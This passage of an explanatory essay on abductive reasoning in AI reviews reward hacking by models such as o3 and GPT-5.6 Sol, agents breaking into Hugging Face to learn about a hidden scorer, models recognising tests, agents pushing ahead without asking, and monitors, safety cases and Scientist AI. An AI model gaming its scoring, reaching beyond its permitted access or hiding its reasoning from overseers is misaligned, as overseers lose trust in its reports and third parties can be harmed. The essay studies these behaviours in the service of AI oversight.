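Guessing would average 50 per cent, so the model did no better than chance on the disguised cases. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* concludes that on these cases the model behaves as though it were recalling rather than judging. Relativity was an exception to the general decline, apparently because the model recognised the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) even when the symbols around it were renamed.

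The invented cases cast doubt on this conclusion. The model could not have read about them, yet they account for 14 of the 23 correct answers lost when the names were replaced. Removing meaningful names evidently makes a problem harder even when there is nothing to recall. The experiment also used only five problems, so its 60 trials are weak evidence of how the model would do on others. And because the model only had to choose between two explanations, the experiment did not test whether it could come up with either one.

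### Working out the rules of a game

Unpublished problems avoid leaks and need no disguise. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, succeeds the coloured-grid puzzles on which Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting and watching what happens.

Suppose a player presses an arrow key four times, and each time a blue square moves one cell to the right. Expecting the fifth press to do the same is induction. On the fifth press, the square stays where it is, next to a grey cell. If grey cells were walls, that would explain why the square stopped, so the player has reason to suspect that they are walls. This inference is abduction. The player can then deduce that the square will also stop at other grey cells, and test this by moving it towards one. The games therefore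 require Peirce's whole cycle, including the choice of experiments, which most of the explanation benchmarks leave out.

These games usually require only modest abduction. Walls, keys and doors are familiar from many other games, so a player can often explain what happens by combining concepts it already has. It has to come up with the explanation without a list of options, but it seldom needs a concept as new as curved space-time.

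Scores rose quickly. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all the games, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best AI model when the games were released, scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

These scores depend on the harness, the program that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness that favours no company. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps in view. The higher score is not comparable with other models' scores on the standard harness, and the gap between Astra's two scores is due to the change of harness, not progress over time. The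 gap suggests that many of Astra's failures on the standard harness came from losing track of what had happened rather than from an inability to form the right hypothesis. Graph of States also benefited from a separate record of the evidence.

### What a convincing test would need

To show that a model can form a new explanation of nature, testers would have to rule out leaks of the answer into its training text far more thoroughly than anyone has so far. Outsiders need to be able to search that text. Luo and colleagues have released their materials, and Levine, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, promises to do his best to share Talkie's data, or at least the scripts for reproducing it. It would also help to train a second model in the same way, but with a few accounts of relativity deliberately added to its training text. If its answers looked much like those of the model under test, testers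 should suspect a leak.

There may never be enough text from before 1907 to train a model as capable as today's best. Testers can instead give a current model a problem that somebody solved after its training ended. The question about cf-PICIs that Penadés and Costa put to Co-Scientist was close to such a test, but a 2023 paper already contained most of the answer. Discoveries as radical as general relativity are also too rare for testers to wait for the next one.

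Testers must also avoid giving too much away in the question. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, argue that the main skill AI lacks in physics is posing the right questions and inventing the principles that guide a new theory. They classify discoveries as new solutions, new laws or new mathematical frameworks, and they put only a question mark for AI under the last heading. A tester who asks why gravitational and inertial mass are equal has already done much of this for the AI. A fairer prompt would provide the physics of the period, including the puzzles that led nowhere, and ask what most needs explaining.

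Rival hypotheses are necessary because a theory can explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit and still be wrong. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall accounted for the anomaly by changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016. A marker who accepted any formula that fits the orbit would have to accept Hall's. The model should therefore compare its theory with others and derive a prediction that distinguishes them. General relativity accounts for Mercury's orbit without any adjustable number, and it predicts that the sun bends light passing its edge by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Einstein had calculated in 1911.

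The scoring method and the number of attempts have to be fixed before the test. Anyone who knows what Einstein wrote and reads 10,000 vague answers will probably find one that resembles it. A bad scoring method can also reward an empty answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an extreme example, in which a model of a chaotic system had to predict its own future states. A model that turned every state into zero passed on 124 of 129 systems, because zero is very easy to predict. It failed on all 129 once the researchers also required it to preserve quantities chosen in advance.

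## Solutions that designers did not intend

An unintended solution meets a stated goal in a way that the people who set the goal did not foresee or want, such as predicting zero every time. Computers have produced unintended solutions for decades. The early cases needed only random changes and a score, with no reasoning about the goal. Agents built on language models can also form a hypothesis about how their work will be scored and act on it.

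### A circuit that nobody designed

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a 1996 circuit that worked in a way no engineer had planned. Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, wanted a reconfigurable chip to distinguish tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second. The chip was a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer could set, and he used 100 of them. The circuit had no clock or other timing parts. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task impossible.

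A string of 1,800 bits specified all the settings, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10⁵⁴². Thompson searched them with a genetic algorithm:

1. The computer generates 50 random strings.
2. It loads each string into the chip, plays five bursts of each tone and measures the average output voltage. A circuit scores well if its output for one tone differs greatly from its output for the other.
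3. The best string survives unchanged. The computer makes 49 new ones, mostly by combining high scorers, and flips a few bits at random.
4. The process returns to step 2.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. After about 4,100 generations, the best one did it without visible error. The computer reached generation 5,000 in two to three weeks, having tried about 250,000 circuits.

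The final circuit needed only 32 cells. Thompson identified them by holding cells at a fixed value and checking whether the circuit got worse. Some cells mattered even though no path of wires led from them to the output. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Engineers avoid relying on such effects because nobody can calculate on paper how every piece of metal and silicon affects the rest. The algorithm could use them because it kept whatever raised the score, without calculating how it worked.

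The circuit was also fitted to the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked across the range of about 10°C to which the chip had been exposed, but made mistakes when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. Moving it to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 per cent, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

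Thompson's algorithm used no hypotheses. It flipped bits without regard to why a circuit had failed, whereas EURISKO proposed rules that would explain why one fleet had beaten another. Thompson's algorithm needed only many variants, a score for each, and small improvements that led towards a solution. Earlier attempts failed because the score recorded only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not raise it.

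### Welcome and unwelcome surprises

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 such stories from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. In many of them, what the researchers scored was not quite what they wanted:

| What the researchers wanted | What they scored | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures that walk or crawl | Average speed over ten seconds | Tall creatures that fell over |
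| A program that sorts numbers | Whether the output was in order | A program that returned an empty list |
| A program with the correct output | How closely the output matched a file of answers | A program that deleted the answers |
| A network that learns which items are poisonous | Correct choices, with food and poison always alternating | A network that ignored the items and alternated |

Other surprises were legitimate. One team used an algorithm to search in simulation for the fastest way a six-legged robot could walk, for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without its feet touching the ground, but the algorithm found a way for it to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such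 surprises happen.

The best-known welcome surprise came from AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human player would choose that move at about 1 in 10,000. It won the game, and professional players came to admire the move.

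Neural networks guided AlphaGo's search by suggesting promising moves and estimating who would win. This was not abduction either, because AlphaGo had no surprising observation to explain. The move was welcome because AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win and the rules of Go define winning completely, whereas a creature's average speed is only a stand-in for walking.

### Passing a test without knowing that it is one

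One of the stories shows that programs can behave differently in a test without understanding that they are being tested. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and sometimes mutate. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he had the system measure each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and delete the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

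The organisms' speed stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. He switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment, but the speed still rose. Some organisms now randomly skipped the tasks that made them faster. One that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking each family line in the normal environment and removing any organism that was faster than its ancestors.

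Any mutation that hid an organism's speed helped it survive, so these organisms needed no concept of a test. Behaving differently in tests than elsewhere is therefore not enough to show that a system has inferred anything.

### What abduction adds

Selection can preserve a trick only after some variant has stumbled on it and scored well. An agent that can infer how a task is scored may use a suitable trick on its first attempt. Its reasoning can take the form that Peirce described:

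1. The agent observes something surprising, such as an unguarded file of answers.
2. If the job were a test of honesty, the file would be there as a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that the job is a test.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 job in 20 is a test, and that an unguarded answer file appears in 40 per cent of tests but only 1 per cent of real jobs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a job with such a file is a test is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0095), or about 0.68. An agent could infer that it is probably being tested, even if it has never seen that test before. It could then look for more evidence, or behave as it thinks the testers want. It could also be wrong, since nearly a third of the jobs with such a file would be real.

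### Exploiting a score

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has found many cases of models exploiting its scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. Most of the examples in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) come from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out. It also disabled part of the timing, so the calculation seemed to take almost no time.

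An early version of o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7 per cent of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks, and in about 30 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks were also harder and used different supporting software. The true rates may be higher on both. When METR compared two ways of detecting reward hacking on an older model, the two methods found five cases in total, but only two of those cases were found by both.

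Ignorance of what users want does not explain all of this behaviour. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the calculation task followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, it reliably said its actions were acceptable. On one task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. When the instructions presented that task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in 14 of 20 attempts.

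An agent that can read its scoring function can deduce from the code how to exploit it. When the scoring is hidden, exploiting it requires abduction. METR (2026) found examples of this in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. To do this, it had to suppose that the tests existed and devise a way of learning about them, which comes close to Peirce's cycle of hypothesis and experiment.

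METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. This made its main measurement, the 50 per cent time horizon, almost meaningless. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR estimated it from more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the result depended on how it counted the cheating:

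| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave them out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Excluding the attempts does not help much, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures robust. From other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

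### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many agents when about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their instructions were to solve each task in one intended way. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour.

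Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked, not by stealing the answers. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. They could not see the scorer, but they concluded from a research paper about the test that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them if they had not solved the task as intended.

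The agents were wrong about the scorer, but much of their effort went into getting around the check they expected. They had inferred something they could not observe and went looking for evidence of it, as astronomers did when they searched for the hypothesized planet Vulcan. The agents went into another company's computers because they hoped to find out more. Reading about the scorer alone would not have led them there.

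This judgement warrants caution. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on that model. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and its analysis often reflected the agents' point of view. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

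### Recognising a test

Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has risen in several measurements. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a joint study that included an early version of o3. OpenAI revisited that work in March 2026 and reported that o3 remarked that it was in an alignment test in a growing share of such tests during one stage of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The share rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training had not included alignment tests. The model never made such remarks on tests of ability.

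OpenAI also measured "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. In one test it became more frequent while the chain of reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning probably does not explain the increase in that test. It was rare in ordinary use, where OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled conversations with its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now has a section on metagaming.

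In newer studies, researchers ask models directly whether a record comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's older ones.

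This measures whether a model can spot a test when asked, but a model that can do so may never consider the question otherwise. The comparison could also be skewed, because the models rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real conversation explained 11 per cent of the variation in the scores, and they corrected for this.

A model can get better at recognising tests while mentioning them less often, so its remarks can be a poor guide to what it recognises. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

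Researchers therefore also look inside models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it examined, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones. This alone is weak evidence, because the classifier may detect differences in wording that don't affect the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite stronger evidence from experiments in which altering such internal signals changed the models' safety-related behaviour.

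### Habit, inference or a faulty test

None of this has to involve abduction. As METR points out, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and exploiting the scoring system often scores well. A model could learn to look for hidden tests without any hypothesis about why this works, just as Ofria's organisms came to stop copying themselves. METR may have seen an example of this on one programming task, where o3 often tried to read answers as if they were available, although there were none. This could have been a mistaken inference or a habit that had been rewarded in training.

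Another explanation is that the tests were faulty. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs in the Hugging Face case could not be attacked in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues think this led agents to look for ways to cheat. METR also believes the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat. A model may treat a hacking test as a game in which finding an unusual way to win is part of the challenge.

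Both explanations are probably partly right, but neither rules out abduction. Training by reward could produce a general ability to work out how a task is scored, just as it has produced models that write long deductive proofs. And an impossible task explains why an agent would look for another way to pass, but not how it decides what the hidden scorer is probably checking. Experiments could help to separate the explanations:

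| Change to the test | Expected result if a habit is responsible | Expected result if the model infers how it is scored |
|---|---|---|
| Use a hidden scoring method unlike any in training | The model repeats old tricks | The model investigates and adapts its approach |
| Plant a false clue about the scoring | The clue makes little difference | The model acts on the clue |
| Reverse what the scoring rewards | Behaviour stays much the same | Behaviour changes to match |

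Researchers could measure how much a faulty test contributes to exploitation by replacing the impossible tasks with similar ones that the agents can solve. If exploitation almost disappeared, the fault would be the main cause.

OpenAI told an early form of o3 that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its release, which gave it a reason to do badly. In another version, a low score would prevent its release. During training, the model's remarks about being tested increased substantially only in the first version. This suggests that the model was responding to the incentive rather than just to the word "test". But the instructions stated the incentive openly, so the model did not have to infer it. In a different test, the model considered a wider range of ideas about what was being rewarded as training went on, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Reasoning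 about a score therefore does not always change what a model does.

The Hugging Face incident resembles the experiment with a false clue because the agents acted on a mistaken belief about the scorer. This favours the explanation that they inferred what to do rather than followed a fixed habit. The evidence is not decisive, though, because the agents might have been trained with scorers that did read the record of their work. Wijk and colleagues did not examine that possibility because the agreed scope of the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

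## Oversight when solutions cannot be foreseen

Like the list of diseases in a covering program, a list of forbidden actions contains only what its writers thought of. An agent that finds original solutions can therefore reach its goal in a harmful way without doing anything on the list.

### Forbidding and permitting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare writing rules for AI to writing laws without loopholes. People who would profit from a loophole work to find one, and a system with enough computing power could exploit even a small ambiguity in its instructions. A stricter approach is to list what the system may do and block everything else.

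Suppose a company's nightly backup runs until nine in the morning, and somebody asks an agent to make it finish by six. The company could forbid the agent from deleting files, turning off encryption or sending data outside the company. Or it could allow the agent only to read the backup program's records and edit its settings.

| The agent's idea | Does the company want it? | With a list of forbidden actions | With a list of permitted actions |
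|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on compression in the settings | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete old files | No | Blocked | Blocked |
| Take over another department's server at night | No | Allowed | Blocked |
| Repair a database fault that makes every file look new | Yes | Allowed | Blocked |
| Change the settings to skip the largest files | No | Allowed | Allowed |

The forbidden list lets the agent take over the server because nobody imagined that it would. The permitted list prevents this, but it also prevents the best solution, repairing the database. To find that solution, the agent had to reason abductively from the surprising fact that the backup copied every file every night. Neither list stops the agent from skipping the largest files. The backup would then finish on time, and the company might not notice the missing files until a disk failed.

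The permitted list tends to lead to less serious mistakes. If it blocks the repair, the agent can report the fault and ask for permission, which delays the repair a little. This works only if the agent asks. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model would push ahead with a task without asking the user.

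Adding a rule against skipping files would fix this case but not the next one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real example from limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, which failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. This approach is sensible when people can undo the mistakes, but it would be a terrible way to discover that a model can help someone invent a weapon.

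### Known and new weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for deciding what safeguards a model needs, has separate thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons. According to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

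The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it previously described a model that assists expert-backed teams with moderate resources. A model now has to be able to stand in for the world's leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it could change which models meet the threshold. A model that made a competent team much faster without replacing any leading specialist might have met the old description but would not meet the new one.

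The two thresholds differ much as selective and creative abduction do. Experts can check a model's advice about a known weapon against the existing design. They have no such design to compare with for a new weapon, and nobody should build the weapon to test a model's design.

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model and gave it the same protections. It had been less sure about Claude Mythos 5 in June, when it concluded that the model did not reach CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

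Anthropic again decided that the later Mythos 5.1 could not replace the necessary specialists. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that decision, points out how much the decision depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of, a "black-box" task in designing RNA sequences, dates from May, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 came out. In a black-box task, a model typically sees its proposals' scores but not how they are calculated, so it has to form its own hypotheses about what makes a good design. Such tasks take little work to repeat, but designing a molecule is only one part of developing a weapon.

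Testers could come closer to the definition by giving teams of experts a new but harmless problem and randomly choosing which teams may use the model. But there are few leading specialists, so the trial would be small. Suppose that four of ten teams succeed with the model and two of ten without it. If the same six teams would have succeeded regardless of the model, there would still be a 31 per cent chance of at least four of them being assigned to the group with the model. The doubled success rate would therefore be weak evidence that the model helped.

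Another option is to test whether the model can reach a harmless discovery that a laboratory has made but not published, as Penadés and Costa did with Co-Scientist. Failure would prove little about the limits of the model's abilities, because better tools or a more patient user might have got better results from it.

### Safety cases

A developer can use a threshold to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but not to judge whether those safeguards are good enough. A safety case addresses that question. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments first. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early paper on applying them to AI, presents them as one way for companies building the most advanced models to explain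 why they think their systems are safe enough.

A safety case requires the developer to show that harm is unlikely whatever the agent does, so critics no longer have to name the dangerous action in advance. For the backup, the company might argue that the agent works only on a copy of the system, and that another program restores the backed-up files and compares each one with the original before any change goes live. That comparison would reveal the missing files even if nobody had foreseen that the agent might skip them.

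On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, these documents would amount to safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

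The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three kinds of safeguard:

- Alignment training. Developers repair faulty training tasks, penalise attempts to exploit the scoring and track how often the model recognises a test. Automated graders do not see the model's reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its thoughts.
- Containment. Developers use their own models to attack the isolated environments in which training takes place, then close any gaps. They keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter.
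- Monitoring. A live system looks for misbehaviour and alerts a person on call.

If nobody answers a priority alert in time, the training run stops automatically. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, also describes how people would review a safety case. Someone other than its writer looks for flaws and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders in research and safety and to the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a new discovery, such as a security hole, might invalidate the safety case, the company has to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

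The dissent report is the part of the proposal best suited to unforeseen solutions, because it makes someone responsible for thinking of other explanations. Safety cases often depend on inference to the best explanation. For example, if a model never sabotages anything in a test, it may have no tendency to do so, or it may have recognised the test. But the proposal leaves every veto with an OpenAI employee, and it covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

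In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to each new stage. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests do not lead them to do so.
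- They have not tried to during internal use.
- If they did, their reasoning would be detectable.

The two claims that nothing has happened depend on the claim about detection, because a lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence if nobody could have detected one. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will not get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

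### An AI system without goals

In a 2025 paper, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose that developers build a "Scientist AI", which generates and weighs explanations but does not pursue goals. Its world model proposes theories that would explain the data, and its inference machine uses them to give the probability of an answer to a question.

The system weighs its theories by Bayes' rule. A theory *T* that takes *b* bits to write down has a prior that halves with every extra bit, so after data *D* its posterior is

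P(*T* | *D*) ∝ 2^(−*b*) × P(*D* | *T*)

To estimate whether an action would do harm, the system averages over the theories instead of choosing the best one:

P(harm | *D*) = Σ P(harm | *T*) × P(*T* | *D*)

One example is the proposal to skip the largest files in the backup. The system has detected employees opening some of these files and has generated two theories. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Length (bits) | Relative prior | Likelihood | Posterior | Probability of harm |
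|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The files are temporary copies | 10 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Some files are the only record of customers' orders | 12 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

The overall probability of harm is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.90, or about 0.46, so a cautious company would block the change. A system that relied on only one of the two equally good theories might have reported a risk of only 1 per cent. Used this way, Scientist AI is a guardrail for other agents and can reject actions that nobody listed in advance.

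Real questions involve far too many theories to sum over exactly, so Bengio and colleagues would train neural networks to approximate the answers, using methods like those Hu and colleagues used to fill in the story of the hungry cat. They would also have the system treat "someone wrote X" as an observation and "X is true" as one possible cause of it. A language model that learns to continue human text can pick up people's errors, lies and wish to survive, whereas Scientist AI is meant to explain why people write such things.

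Bengio et al. (2025) argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act and goals. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could act only by reporting probabilities. It would still do full abductive reasoning, so if it works, a machine can find explanations without having goals.

A guardrail that averages over theories would also have the problem of the bad lot, since every theory it considers might be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They suggest giving the system all the theories that scientists have already proposed, but concede that this would not guarantee finding better ones. If the system never generates the theory that predicts an action's harm, its average will omit that harm. Such a guardrail should still miss fewer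 harms than a handwritten list, which also omits harms that its writers did not think of.

### Dangerous answers and hidden agents

An honest system can still be dangerous, because a correct hypothesis about how a disease spreads is as useful to an attacker as to a doctor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could use Scientist AI to design weapons or propaganda. They propose using a second copy of the system to estimate the harm from releasing an answer, and withholding the answer if the risk is too high. That estimate depends largely on who is asking and why, and users can lie about both.

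Anyone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent. A simple program could ask it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The goal would be the user's rather than Scientist AI's, but the two programs together would act like any other agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say technical measures need the support of laws and treaties.

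Predictions can also make themselves true. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it predicts that the bank will survive, the bank may survive. Either prediction could turn out to be accurate, so even a system with no goals has to choose between the two outcomes. One proposal, from the 2025 paper, is to ask the system what would happen if nobody heard its prediction.

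In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead separate the Predictor from a "scaffold", ordinary code that decides which predictions to release. If several predictions would be self-fulfilling, the scaffold chooses between them by rules that people have written. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this moves the choice from the Predictor to the scaffold but doesn't remove it. This is still an improvement, because people can inspect the scaffold's rules.

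The 2026 paper's main advance is a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that behaves like a hidden agent. Developers would train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what its predictions bring about. The argument then groups possible Predictors by how far their answers depart from the correct posterior, and arrives at a bound:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

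*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. Suppose a harmful plan needs 40 separate underestimates of risk, and a Predictor with random errors makes each one half the time. Only about one Predictor in a trillion would make all 40. If training multiplied that share by no more than a million, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be below one in a million.

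The bound is only as accurate as its two numbers, and nobody has measured either for a real system. The 40 errors in this example are independent, but one mistaken belief about a chemical could cause them all, which would make *R* far larger. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because nothing in training should favour dangerous Predictors over equally accurate harmless ones. That is plausible, but training might favour some dangerous ones by accident, as critics of such arguments fear.

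Bengio and colleagues also exclude much from their claim, including honest mistakes from lack of data, deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built around the Predictor. They have not yet written a complete algorithm for sorting text into facts and claims, and everything else depends on that step. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system. For example, if an agent proposes installing a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the consequences, and independent checks and operational controls would add protection.

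### Automated alignment research

Machines that find unforeseen solutions could also find better ways to make AI safe. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each kind, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing methods, and sharing the results.

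On each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers measured how far a method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A method that raised a model's score from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, closed half the gap. The researchers combined these results into the agents' score using a geometric mean, which is zero if the score on any benchmark does not improve, and rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

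The best method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. These methods mostly worked in longer simulated conversations too, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents had changed the models' behaviour and not just their scores. The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience of AI safety research for ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on every failure for which people had proposed one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was lopsided in several ways:

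- People proposed ideas for only seven of the ten failures.
- Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents could revise theirs repeatedly.
- The agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best would still appear about five points better than it was.
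- The strongest researchers at leading companies might have done better.

For these reasons, Chen and colleagues treat it as evidence that agents can try methods on a scale that people cannot match, rather than as a direct comparison. That seems right. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results, though all the agents had read the human literature.

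The study itself shows how prohibitions can miss some forms of cheating. A monitor checked each method's code against three rules: no copying from stronger models, no use of benchmark data and no larger model to generate training data. The researchers later found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, which none of the three rules prohibited. A second monitor, which read the agents' full records after each run, caught them. None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported as the best.

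The agents succeeded in addressing failures that people had already identified and learned to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research instead involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check. If agents failed to find a solution, people would at least know. It would be worse if the agents produced a convincing solution with a serious error that neither people nor other agents noticed. Language models agree only weakly with experts about research ideas, so using them as reviewers may not help much.

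Chen and colleagues accept that their agents cannot address a failure that has no benchmark. They suggest training a model to forecast new failures, using what developers knew about each generation of AI systems to predict what went wrong in the next. Researchers could test such a forecaster on past generations. But it would learn from failures that people eventually noticed, and the failures that matter most for oversight may be of a kind no earlier system has shown.
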